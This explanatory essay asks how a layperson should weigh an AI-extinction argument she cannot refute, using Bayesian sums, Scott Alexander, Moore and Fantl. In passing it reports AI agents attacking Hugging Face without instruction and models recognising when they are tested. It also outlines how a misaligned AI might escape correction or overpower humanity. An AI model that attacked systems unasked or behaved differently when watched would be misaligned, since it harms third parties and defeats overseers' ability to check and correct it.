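# Alarming arguments one cannot refute: how to weigh them, and what meeting them does to people

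## A frightening argument and a reader who cannot answer it

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) may one day kill every human being. This is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For years the argument circulated mainly among philosophers, computer scientists and the readers of a few online forums. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, the argument reached many non-specialists, who lack the training to check its technical steps. A non-specialist can usually follow the argument and often finds nothing wrong with it. Philosophers have written a good deal about whether someone in her position should believe such an argument, which is a question about evidence and reasoning. How the argument affects her is a question for psychology.

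One such reader, a content writer with a degree in English literature, described her own encounter in a post to a forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and takes AI risk seriously. Judging by its references, she wrote the post in the second half of 2023. It mentions that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had left Google, which he did that May, and it refers to a forecasting contest as "recent" when the organisers published its results in July.

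She had tried ChatGPT and begun to worry about her job. Her employer called a meeting to promise that people would keep leading the work "for now", which did not comfort her much, and she decided to read up on the subject. One of Hinton's media appearances turned her fear of losing her job into a fear of dying. Looking for someone less bleak, she found an episode of the podcast Bankless with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of the best-known pessimists in the field. She describes herself as prone to existential anxiety, so her reaction doesn't show how the average listener would react. But in the *Full Transcript* of that episode, one of the hosts tells the other soon after the interview that he is still "dealing with it" and asks, with a laugh, for some counselling.

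At first she thought she had found a doomsday cult. She spent a month looking for the moderate majority that should surround it, searching articles for a sentence saying that a minority fear the worst but most experts disagree. She never found one she could rely on. A survey with a median estimate of about 5% almost reassured her, but it was hard to reconcile with the experienced experts who thought doom nearly inevitable.

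By the time she wrote, she was spending every free second collecting predicted dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people in all areas) and figures for "p(doom)", slang for the probability that someone gives to an AI catastrophe. She skim-read because most of the technical and philosophical detail was beyond her. According to some sources she would die in three years, according to others in ten or in the late 2030s, and according to others there was nothing to worry about. She wrote that it was like having diagnoses from about 30 different doctors. Her position was arguably worse, because a patient can ask for another test, and nobody has a test for what a machine that does not yet exist will do. Her friends and family thought her fears were ridiculous. She could no longer see much point in saving money or looking for a job she liked.

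### The warnings of September 2026

Three years later a much larger public met the same claim within a few days. On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and explained why on the social platform X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two days later Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, counted over 150 million views and complained that Coxon had not said what people should do about it. By then the warning had also been on evening television, in a seven-minute PBS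 News Hour segment, *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026).

Coxon's claims were not new. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman noted in CNN's *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Anthropic was founded by employees who left OpenAI because they were worried about safety. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was more shocked that people still working at the company agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to want and do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Hubinger added that current models pose no such threat, and that Anthropic does not yet have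 a plan for aligning a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. Coxon told CNN much the same about current models.

Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) quotes him as calling the probability of something bad very low if "we build in the right way" and very high if not. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part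 2* (2026) rejected the picture of AI as a roll of cosmic dice with fixed odds, since the odds depend on what builders and governments choose to do. That may be right, but it helps a bystander less than it seems to, because she does not make those choices and still has to guess how likely other people are to make them well.

People read these statements very differently. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes a range of reactions to Amodei's essay, from those who call it a marketing ploy before Anthropic's IPO to those who think its proposal goes nowhere near far enough. The marketing theory fits Coxon less well, since he told Axios that he had left before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from the company's valuation (*Scoop*, 2026).

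Coxon's most repeated sentence is a claim about what AI developers believe, and that claim could be true even if AI were harmless. Hubinger's reply supports it for at least one senior researcher. Neither sentence gives the reasoning behind the belief, so millions of people saw little more than the conclusion and the credentials of those who hold it. The forum reader had also listened to the reasoning.

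### The argument step by step

An argument, in the sense that matters here, is a set of statements, the premises, that someone puts forward as grounds for a further statement, the conclusion. The case for fearing AI comes in many versions, but most of them need something like these six premises:

1. Companies will probably build AI systems far more capable than people at science, planning, persuasion and other intellectual work.
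2. Such a system may end up with goals that differ from the ones its makers intended.
3. If it does, its makers may fail to notice in time, or may be unable to correct it or switch it off.
4. A system that capable could overpower humanity.
5. Having done so, it would pursue its goals in ways that leave no one alive.
6. Competition will push developers ahead before anyone has solved the problems of goals and correction.

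The conclusion is that AI may kill everyone.

On capability, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and co-author, told the podcast host Jim Rutt that the intelligence he means is what separates humans from mice and let humans make nuclear weapons. Sceptics answer that present methods will stall well short of that. A forum discussion titled *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* cites a figure of 76% for experts who thought the current approach unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence. One participant made the fair point that most of those experts could still see a 10% chance of it. The experts also answered before the acceleration that Amodei reports.

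The premise about goals rests on how developers make these systems. They reward behaviour during training and hope that the right goals result, rather than writing the goals in directly. Believers in the risk often compare this with evolution, which shaped people to leave descendants. Very few men devote themselves to donating sperm, even though doing so could give them many descendants. An AI could likewise know what its developers wanted without wanting it itself. Amodei has objected that the pessimists rely on a hidden assumption that an AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A participant in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion of the earlier essay in which he made this objection, replied that this is a conclusion the pessimists have argued for carefully, not an assumption.

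Coxon worries that more capable models are getting harder to monitor, and therefore to correct. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he regards it as routine by now for models to recognise when someone is testing them. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model knows it is a test. The best-known reply is that judging work is easier than doing it. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, reasons that people could therefore supervise a system slightly smarter than themselves, use it to help supervise the next, and so on. He adds that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had proved easy to align, though he grants that this does not settle the matter for smarter systems. The Hugging Face attack makes that evidence look weaker than it did when he wrote, but it does not refute his reasoning about supervision.

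Soares thinks something much smarter than people could overpower humanity by making its own, stronger weapons. The obvious reply is that people would have powerful AI too, and Amodei expects well-built systems to be among the best defences against badly built ones. He fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but that forecast falls far short of extinction.

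Short versions of the argument tend to omit the fifth premise, but the argument needs it because a system that could overpower us would not necessarily kill us. Defenders of the premise say that people would be in the way, or would be using resources the system wanted for something else. One can reply that a system indifferent to people might get what it wants and leave them alive.

Coxon relied most on the premise of competition. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but he feared the pressure to come, because a company that has to race must cut corners. The standard counterexample is arms control, since rival states have signed treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Early signs for AI were mixed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies should pace development, while President Trump, by Alberto's account, said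 no.

### What it would take to answer it

None of these objections is decisive, and a non-specialist will probably find each as hard to assess as the premise it attacks.

An argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are all true. "All whales are fish; all fish have gills; so all whales have gills" is valid but not sound, because whales are not fish. Pointing that out refutes the argument, since refuting an argument means showing what is wrong with it. Someone can also reject the conclusion, which means coming to think it false, without refuting the argument. A sailor who has watched whales come up to breathe can do this without any idea which premise is wrong. A person can instead suspend judgement and do neither.

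The validity of the AI argument needs some care, because the argument is full of words like "may" and "could", and several things that are each possible need not be possible together. A friend may be in Paris at noon tomorrow, and may be in Rome at noon tomorrow, but it does not follow that she may be in both. The argument works only if each premise is about what may happen given the earlier ones. Even then, its conclusion is only about what may happen. Much of what frightened the forum reader was people telling her that she *would* die, and when, which is a far stronger claim than the six premises support as they stand.

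How strong a "may" a person accepts depends on their credence, which is how probable they take a claim to be, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A credence need not rest on a record of past cases. In the discussion under her post, one commenter held that a figure for extinction by supervolcano reflects how often such things happen, while a figure for extinction by AI reflects only the state of our knowledge. Another thought this was a difference of degree, since no one has a long record of volcanoes destroying civilisations either. On either view, a low credence can still matter. Someone who gives AI extinction a 5% chance disbelieves it in the ordinary sense of the word, but may well lie awake over it. Suspending judgement does not commit anyone to a credence of one half, since a person may have no settled figure, or a wide range of them.

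### Three questions that feel like one

The forum reader wrote that she had no idea what to believe and did not know how to cope with not knowing which world she was in. These are separate problems, and both stem from the question she spent her evenings on, whether the argument is true.

Whether the argument is right depends on machines, companies and governments, not on the reader's abilities. What she should believe depends on the evidence within her reach, so she can reason well and still be wrong. In the same way, a juror who acquits a guilty man because the prosecution proved too little has done her job properly, even though she has the facts wrong. Another self-described layperson, replying to a call to shut down AI development, wrote that for every argument, some people who knew more had accepted it and others had rejected it. Someone in that position may gain less from studying the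 arguments harder than from finding out why the experts disagree.

How to live in the meantime is a separate question. Jenny Matthews, a therapist, told CBS News that it is reasonable to be concerned, and asked when the worry starts consuming a person's days. A person can judge something dangerous (concern) without suffering over it (distress) or being unable to function because of it (impairment). The forum reader reported some of all three. She also seems to have thought that only an answer about AI could cure her distress and impairment, which is why she kept looking for one more estimate. Yet some of what she had given up never depended on that answer. Even if her chance of dying within a few years were 50%, ten times the survey figure she had found, she would still have a 50% chance of needing the savings.

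## What it shows when you cannot refute an argument

People who can find nothing wrong with an argument often feel that they ought to accept it, and that refusing would be stubborn or even dishonest. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) is a well-known attack on that feeling. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, first posted it on LiveJournal and republished it with slight edits in 2019 as Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. A friend in business had complained to him that potential hires lacked the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought people should accept the conclusion of a valid argument even when they find it unpopular or inconvenient. (He presumably meant an argument whose premises also look true, since validity alone is no reason to believe a conclusion.) Alexander nodded, but a few hours later he decided that it would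 be a terrible idea for people to believe arguments this way.

### Velikovsky and his rivals

When Alexander was young, he used to read pseudohistory. He considered Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which redates much of ancient Egyptian history, an example of the genre at its best. The book seemed so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did, they seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had fallen for it. Then he read the rebuttals to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted the book. He changed his mind this way several more times.

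He got out of this mostly by reading other crackpots. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, all of them seemed to have overwhelming evidence, and their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a folk memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. At least some of the arguments had to be wrong, although he could not fault any of them. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. Since he did not want to spend thirty years learning it properly, he decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

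A reader can test how well she judges arguments without knowing the subject. Suppose she reads ten incompatible theories of the Flood and finds the argument for each one convincing. A sound argument has a true conclusion, and at most one of the ten conclusions is true, so she has missed a flaw in at least nine of the arguments. She still doesn't know what the flaws are, but she has learned that she can't reliably spot them in arguments like these.

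The forum reader could have tried the same test on her collection of predicted dates, which could not all be right. But the comparison with Velikovsky is limited, because the Flood theorists agreed on little except that the professors were wrong, while several of her sources agreed that AI would kill her and disagreed about when. Their disagreement is a good reason to distrust the dates but a much weaker reason to distrust their shared claim.

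In psychology, learned helplessness is when an animal or a person stops trying after finding that nothing it does helps. Alexander calls his own attitude *epistemic* learned helplessness, where "epistemic" means "to do with knowledge". If somebody gives him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was nothing like what historians think, he will agree that it makes complete sense and then refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that it is right. He does this only with notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks people with less education do well to do it much more widely, because otherwise any politician, swindler or smooth-talking partner could talk them into anything.

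He criticizes a broader habit that he and his readers call "taking ideas seriously", which means changing one's beliefs, and then one's life, when an argument supports doing so. He estimates, without having measured it, that this is the wrong strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time. The people he knows who are best at it are also the cleverest, and he suspects that anyone less clever would quickly get into trouble. Even they make exceptions. He had never heard a coherent reply to the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, but he had also never met anyone who fully accepted it and lived accordingly.

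That last observation is weaker than it looks, because a person can believe an argument and carry on as normal. One commenter on Scott's original post gave the simulation argument a credence of about 60% and said his life was much the same as before, because he couldn't see what he should do differently. The AI argument is different, because people who believe it can easily think of things to change. The forum reader, for example, lost interest in saving money.

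### How much the failure is worth

Alexander ignores such arguments because, if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, an argument's convincingness is no evidence either way. In that case, he should keep his prior, the credence he had before he heard the argument. He calls this the correct Bayesian action, after Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a credence in light of evidence.

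Whether he is right depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The hypothesis here is that the argument is sound, and the observation is that the reader cannot answer it. Bayes's theorem then gives a short rule:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 5% of arguments of some kind are sound, so the odds that any one of them is sound are 5 to 95. (This invented figure is a credence that an argument is sound, not a probability of extinction.) A novice finds 90% of the sound arguments unanswerable and imagines a flaw in the rest. She also finds 60% of the unsound ones unanswerable. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 90/60, or 1.5, and when she can't answer an argument, the odds that it is sound rise to 7.5 to 95, a credence of about 7%. An expert who also finds 90% of the sound arguments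 unanswerable, but misses the flaw in only 10% of the unsound ones, has a ratio of 9. When she can't answer an argument, the odds rise to 45 to 95, or about 32%.

The same sums are easier to see with 1,000 arguments, of which 50 are sound:

| Reader | Sound arguments she cannot answer | Unsound arguments she cannot answer | Likelihood ratio | Credence that an unanswerable argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
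| Misses 90% of flawed arguments | 45 of 50 | 855 of 950 | 1 | 5% |
| Novice, misses 60% | 45 of 50 | 570 of 950 | 1.5 | about 7% |
| Expert, misses 10% | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 9 | about 32% |

Alexander's conclusion holds only if the ratio is exactly 1, as in the top row. Anyone even slightly better at answering bad arguments than good ones should become a little more confident in an argument they can't answer. But his friend's principle does far worse. Going from 5% to more than 50% takes a ratio above 19, so even this expert should not believe an argument merely because she can't answer it. She would first have to be able to answer more than 95% of the unsound ones.

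In ancient history the difference between 5% and 7% hardly matters, and Alexander's policy is a good approximation. But he overstates it when he refuses to admit any possibility of being wrong. Keeping a prior of 5% means still thinking there is a 5% chance, which may be enough to worry about if the argument is about a catastrophe.

The novice learns more when she thinks she has found a flaw than when she finds none. She thinks so for 5 of the 50 sound arguments and 380 of the 950 unsound ones, so her credence that the argument is sound drops from 5% to a little over 1%. This assumes she is as fair to unwelcome arguments as to others. If a conclusion frightens her so much that she imagines flaws in 40% of the sound arguments for it, she finds fault with sound and unsound arguments equally often, and neither finding a flaw nor failing to find one should change her credence.

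When a novice and an expert both fail to answer the same argument, the expert's opinion has to move much further than the novice's. A conscientious novice might feel that she ought to move as far as an expert would in her place, but she does not know that an expert would have failed too. If the argument is unsound, this expert finds the flaw nine times out of ten. If the novice learned that a competent and fair-minded expert had looked hard and found nothing, that would be new evidence, and much better evidence than her own failure.

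All of this is about whether the argument is sound, but an unsound argument may still have a true conclusion. "All whales are fish; all fish live in water; so all whales live in water" has a false premise, but whales do live in water. So a person's credence in a conclusion can be higher than her 7% credence that the argument for it is sound. Suppose the novice thinks the conclusion has a 4% chance of being true if the argument is unsound. Then her credence in the conclusion rises from about 9% to about 11%. If she later finds a fatal flaw in the argument, it falls only to 4%.

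An argument may also contain factual claims that a reader can check without judging the whole argument. A reader who cannot reliably judge whether a superintelligence could escape control can still check Coxon's claim that AI models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. If that claim is true, it may be evidence even if the argument around it is bad, and Alexander's reasoning does not justify ignoring it.

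### Arguments with practice behind them

The novice missed the flaw in 60% of unsound arguments in general, but the arguments she meets are the ones other people thought worth repeating. Few people repeat an argument that fails at the first question. The person who makes an argument also learns from each audience, drops what didn't work and prepares answers to the usual objections.

Practice improves sound arguments too, but they have less room to improve. Suppose that, among arguments that reach the public, the novice fails to answer 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones. Her likelihood ratio falls to about 1.06, and failing to find a flaw raises her credence only from 5% to 5.3%. Alexander's policy is then almost exactly right. Popular arguments still aren't necessarily worse on average than obscure ones. If sound arguments are harder to answer, they should also spread a little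 more easily, so the novice may start with a slightly higher credence in any argument that has reached her. But she shouldn't count the same advantage again when she fails to answer it.

Alexander later warned, in a post on his next blog, Astral Codex Ten, that people tend to underestimate this danger. He wrote that they feel falsely secure because they were never tempted by conspiracy theories that suit people very unlike them. He warned that other theories will suit them better and won't look like conspiracy theories to them.

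An argument may also go unanswered because nobody who could answer it has taken the trouble. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander recalls that as a teenager he believed for about five years in the writer Graham Hancock's version of the Atlantis story. When he looked for what sceptics had to say, they told him that believers were stupid or racist and that no mainstream historian agreed with them. None of them explained what looked like giant underwater pyramids, which he had learned to scuba dive to see. He had to find out on his own that natural processes can produce rocks that look very artificial.

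Some of the philosophers and computer scientists who first discussed the AI argument could check its steps, which is a harder test than going viral. But most readers of a forum devoted to a danger already find the danger plausible. Coxon's warning went viral without the reasoning, so its spread is almost no evidence of whether the reasoning is good.

Reassuring arguments are also subject to selection. AI companies have products to sell, and most people would rather not expect to die soon, so people will listen to a persuasive case for staying calm. A novice learns as little from being unable to refute that case as from being unable to refute the case for doom.

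### Getting better at judging

The likelihood ratio varies from reader to reader, and a reader may be able to improve hers. A commenter called celandine13 made this objection under Scott's original post. She used to hold roughly his view and was afraid to read things that might delude her, but she then decided that judging strange claims is not that hard. She isn't a biologist, but she can tell whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000, and she knows that a claim that depends on five hypotheses is less likely than one that depends on a single hypothesis. When something interesting isn't obvious nonsense, she checks Wikipedia and reads a scholarly paper. If she is still unsure and interested, she reads several more and asks experts she knows.

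One of her examples was "strong AI", which had confused her. She read papers and textbooks and talked to friends who did AI research until she was fairly sure that her picture of it was more or less accurate. This was nearly ten years before ChatGPT. She doesn't say what her picture was, so nobody can check how well her method worked on the question that matters here.

Another commenter replied that he knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as self-aware and confident, and who thought global warming was a hoax. It is hard to judge one's own judgement because becoming better at spotting bad arguments may feel the same as merely becoming more confident.

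Another commenter, Chris Hallquist, had found that reading enough replies and counter-replies about evolution and creationism eventually makes it clear who is right. Alexander thought this was a special case, because hardly anyone in his position starts out undecided about evolution, and its defenders, some of them biologists, answer creationists point by point, which historians rarely do for pseudohistorians. When someone recommended testing ideas against reality, Alexander replied that this was exactly the problem, because people usually have some freedom to choose which of several conflicting studies to believe. The difficulty is worse for AI because the disputed systems do not exist yet.

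In Astral Codex Ten, he suggests that people improve by practising on questions that experts have already settled. They study the evidence, reach a verdict and compare it with the experts'. He did this with ivermectin, a drug that many people took for Covid-19 and that about thirty studies had seemed to support. This is a sensible way to find out how often one goes wrong, although readers who already know the experts' answer may judge the evidence for it more favourably. Skill at judging drug trials also may not carry over to arguments about machines.

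### What ignoring arguments costs

Someone who refuses to consider weird ideas will mostly learn what counts as weird from the people around her. Alexander admits in an aside that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the belief that sounds weird. His policy would keep someone raised among astrologers believing in astrology for life.

But a familiar prejudice can also protect people from a clever but mistaken argument. A law student commenting on the Slate Star Codex repost had been researching the history of eugenics and found that almost everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the United States Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the only justice to dissent was Pierce Butler, a Catholic whom the student considered wrong about everything else. Butler gave no reasons. If his religion explains his vote, an inherited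 conviction led him to a better answer than the other eight justices reached by reasoning. But if he had grown up among supporters of eugenics, the same stubbornness would have led him to support it too.

So how well the policy works depends on how accurate the beliefs it protects are. Gwern Branwen gave a numerical example in a comment on Scott Alexander's post. Suppose that half of what you believe is false, that 90% of the arguments you hear are true, and that the false ones are exactly as convincing as the true ones. The likelihood ratio is 1, as Alexander requires, yet you would do better to believe everything you hear. This is consistent with Bayes's theorem, because the sensible prior for an argument in that environment is 90%, and someone who keeps her old beliefs is using the wrong prior.

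Another commenter replied that it would be "a neat trick" to end up with so many false beliefs in a place where people mostly tell you the truth. It can happen, though, to someone who leaves a closed sect and moves to a city. A person who has barely thought about AI may be somewhat similar, because her views may come mainly from films. But Gwern's example also requires most of the arguments she hears to be true, which is clearly not the case for a reader who hears conflicting arguments that she will die in three years, in ten years and not at all.

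Alexander concedes that a society in which everybody followed his policy would also never find out that its experts were wrong. He thinks people who never develop epistemic learned helplessness are more likely to become terrorists, homeopaths or followers of Velikovsky, and he is glad that most people are not like them. But he is also glad that some are, because only they can discover that "something basic and unquestionable is wrong" and make others willing to consider it.

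A commenter, komponisto, thought Alexander had the balance wrong, since most people are already too unwilling to think for themselves. He would gladly accept more homeopaths and terrorists in exchange for a more rational population. Alexander answered that loosening people's defences would produce many homeopaths and terrorists for each person it improved, but neither had data on this.

In medicine, the two temperaments can work together. Someone once complained to Alexander that doctors ignore exciting new studies, and also that between 50% and 90% of medical studies are wrong. Alexander thinks the doctors are being sensible. An individual doctor can wait for the trials and reviews, but only because other people are carrying them out. In the 2013 version he admitted that *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, a book attacking the accepted advice on diet, had frightened him. It made a strong case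 that the medical establishment could be very wrong, and he had no good way to tell whether the author was another Velikovsky.

### When there is no consensus to fall back on

Alexander could stop judging arguments about ancient history for himself because he could rely on the professors. They agree that Velikovsky was wrong, they have spent their careers on the evidence, and a layperson can easily find out what they think. Someone who gives up on judging the AI argument has no comparable group of experts to rely on, as the forum reader found after a month of searching.

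He has since written about this problem on Astral Codex Ten, where he describes trying to find out whether premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe mood disturbance before menstruation, is a product of culture. A Slate article citing five studies said it was, and a Vox article citing about as many said it wasn't. Each accused the other side of repeating a sexist myth. Advice to trust science did not help, since both articles claimed to be doing so.

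Even when experts have been surveyed, readers may get the wrong idea of what they said. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the example of a New York Times article reporting that only 36% of economists supported school vouchers, which strongly implied that most opposed them. In fact, 19% were opposed, and nearly half were unsure or hadn't answered. He still thinks people should, to a first approximation, trust experts over their own judgement, but says this rule is easy to exploit because anyone can pose as an expert. In a similar dispute among philosophers, Levy (2025) replies in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* to two critics who had accused him of requiring uncritical deference to apparent experts, and says they misdescribe his view.

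Without a consensus, the prior matters most in the calculation, and a novice has to find her own. Suppose two novices with the same ratio of 1.5 hear the argument about AI and fail to answer it. If one started with a credence of 1% that it was sound and the other with 20%, they should now be at about 1.5% and 27%, which is no closer together than before.

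## Rejecting a conclusion without finding the flaw

Sometimes a person's starting credence is so low that failing to refute an argument should hardly move her. Suppose a novice sees a proof that 1 = 2 and gives it a one-in-a-million chance of being sound. Even if she had the expert's likelihood ratio of 9, failing to find the mistake would only raise that chance to nine in a million. She can say that the proof is wrong and that she has no idea where. Philosophers mostly discuss this way of rejecting a conclusion as an answer to scepticism, the view that people know far less than they think they do. The best-known version comes from the British philosopher G. E. Moore (1873–1958).

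### Moore's pencil

Bertrand Russell held that Moore did not know for certain that the thing in front of him was a pencil. Lecture slides from the University of Hong Kong quote Moore's reply. He counted four assumptions behind Russell's view, and he was more certain that he knew it was a pencil than that any one of the four was true. His reasoning goes like this:

1. If the sceptic's premises are all true, I do not know that this is a pencil.
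2. I do know that this is a pencil.
3. So at least one of the sceptic's premises is false.

The first line is true if the sceptic's argument is valid, and the third follows from the other two, so Moore's argument depends on the second. He keeps it because he is surer of it than he is that the sceptic's premises are all true. He doesn't have to say which premise is false. Philosophers call this the Moorean reply, or the "G. E. Moore shift", and University of Colorado lecture notes trace it to a lecture in which Moore answered David Hume.

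Probability theory supports part of this. The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as probable as all its premises together, so someone who is 98% sure that a conclusion is false cannot consistently be more than 2% sure that all the premises are true. If she was 60% sure of the premises before she saw the conclusion, she has to change one of her figures, but the rule doesn't determine which.

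A sceptic may argue that you don't know you are awake, so you don't know you are standing up. Moore argued the reverse, that he knew he was standing up, so he knew he was awake. In a passage quoted in De Anza College slides, he grants that the point "cuts both ways" and that each argument is as good as the other unless one side can give better reasons.

So the reply is only as good as a person's grounds for denying the conclusion. A smoker can say he is surer that cigarettes are harmless than that all the epidemiologists' premises are true. He may be reporting his confidence accurately, but he shouldn't be so confident. Moore had a stricter standard for his own most famous argument, in which he held up his two hands to prove that there is a world outside the mind. In the lecture, reprinted in Moore (1962), he says that he must know the premise of a proof, not merely believe it.

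### How secure a belief has to be

The American philosopher David Lewis called anything we know better than the premises of any philosophical argument against it a "Moorean fact". One of his examples was that we know a lot. Thomas Kelly asks why anything should have this status in *Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique peut-il gagner ?*, the French translation of a 2005 paper.

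Kelly considers someone who has examined an argument and found no flaw in it. Either the argument has none, or it has one that she isn't informed or clever enough to see. She should believe the conclusion if the first explanation is better and keep her original view if the second is. When an argument denies a Moorean fact, a defender of Moore will always prefer the second. Kelly points out that this dogmatism is unusually modest, because it rests on a low opinion of one's own abilities. The sceptic, by contrast, asks people to distrust appearances but to trust that his argument is as flawless as it appears.

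Kelly also considers why anyone would decide in advance to reject all arguments for a certain conclusion instead of judging each one as it comes. One possible reason is that people make rules for themselves when they expect to be tempted. Someone who knows that sceptics are ingenious can expect one of them to eventually present an argument she can't fault. If she has already decided that its conclusion is reason enough to reject it, she is less likely to fall for it. The drawback is that she decides before hearing the argument.

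Kelly prefers to explain Moorean facts by a rule that you should never give up a belief because of an argument if you know the belief better than you know at least one of the premises. Moorean facts are then the ordinary beliefs we know best. The rule depends on knowledge, so the smoker can't invoke it just because he feels sure. Kelly sympathises with Moore, but he admits that it isn't easy to say how this reply differs from dogmatism, and he thinks several ways of developing it fail.

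In the version Kelly explores, this protection holds only against philosophical arguments, a limit that matters a good deal for AI. A scientific discovery or a suitable experience might still overturn a Moorean fact. Most people once thought it obvious that the ground stood still, and astronomers rightly convinced them otherwise.

Some philosophers think even this protects common sense too much. Susanna Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, argues that scientific arguments always depend on some philosophical assumptions. If a scientific argument can overturn common sense, then those assumptions must deserve more belief than the common-sense claim, and a purely philosophical argument could have premises that are just as good. She also criticises Kelly's view that people should keep their judgements about particular cases and give up the general principles that conflict with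 them. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, also argues that Kelly's case against the sceptic fails. These arguments don't make it reasonable to doubt that one is holding a pencil, but they do suggest that "this goes against common sense" is a weaker objection when the common-sense belief is less secure than that one.

### The dogmatism paradox

Saul Kripke, another American philosopher, noticed that knowing something seems to entitle a person to ignore all future evidence against it. Gilbert Harman put the puzzle into print in 1973. It runs as follows:

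1. I know that p is true.
2. If p is true, any evidence against p is misleading, because it points towards something false.
3. So I know that any evidence against p is misleading.
4. I should disregard evidence that I know to be misleading.
5. So I should disregard any evidence against p that I ever come across.

Each step looks fine, yet hardly anyone thinks that knowing something entitles a person to ignore all later evidence against it. Suppose a woman knows that her car is outside her house because she parked it there an hour ago. Her neighbour phones to say that a truck has just towed it away. By the reasoning above, she can dismiss the report, since anything that conflicts with what she knows must be wrong.

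Harman answers that new evidence can change what a person knows. Before the neighbour's call, the car's owner knew where it was, so she knew any report to the contrary would be mistaken. After the call she no longer knows where it is, so she can't use that knowledge to dismiss the call. This is true even if the neighbour mixed up two blue cars and hers is still there.

That covers strong evidence, but a child's vague remark about a truck might leave her knowledge intact, and then it seems that she may ignore the remark. *What do you do with misleading evidence?* (2004) denies even this, concluding that a person is not in a position to disregard evidence she knows to be misleading. One reason to agree is that weak evidence adds up. If she dismissed each vague remark as it came, ten of them would never make her look out of the window.

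Harman's answer also applies only once the evidence arrives, so she could still unplug the phone beforehand. Kripke's puzzle is partly about deciding in advance to avoid evidence. The best reply is probably that what people ordinarily call knowledge leaves some chance of error. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the car is gone, answering the phone is worth the trouble.

### Fantl's defence of the closed mind

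Most philosophers treat the dogmatic conclusion as a mistake to explain away, but Jeremy Fantl accepts a version of it in his 2018 book *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. He holds that being open-minded about an argument includes being willing to be persuaded by it if you have spent time on it, find every step compelling and can't find a flaw. He thinks people sometimes shouldn't be willing to be persuaded in this way. On his view, someone who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy also knows that any argument for a conspiracy is misleading, and shouldn't let such an argument lower their confidence even if they can't say what is wrong with it.

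Fantl needs to explain how knowledge can survive meeting the argument, since Harman would say that it may not. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl answers that surprising evidence counts for more than unsurprising evidence. An amateur's failure to find a flaw in an argument is unsurprising, so it counts for less. Scott Alexander's "epistemic learned helplessness" also rests on the idea that such failures are unsurprising. Fantl concludes, oddly, that an amateur can keep her knowledge more easily than an expert can.

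The reviewer agrees with some of Fantl's verdicts but thinks he gives the wrong reason for them. The philosopher Graham Priest argues that some contradictions are true, and a layperson may find nothing wrong with his argument. The reviewer says she can still know that contradictions are never true, but only because she has reason to think that most expert logicians do find a flaw in the argument. If the reviewer is right, Fantl's defence is harder to use against the AI argument, because the forum reader could find no expert consensus that the argument is flawed.

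Being an amateur may also weaken her original belief. If she can't tell good climate arguments from bad ones, she presumably couldn't when she heard the arguments that convinced her. Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, likewise questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep one's knowledge. Fantl has replied that laypeople have very strong support for many beliefs outside their expertise, such as that chlorophyll makes plants green. That is true, but nearly all of them got that support from experts, through teachers and textbooks, so the example seems to support the reviewer's view more than Fantl's.

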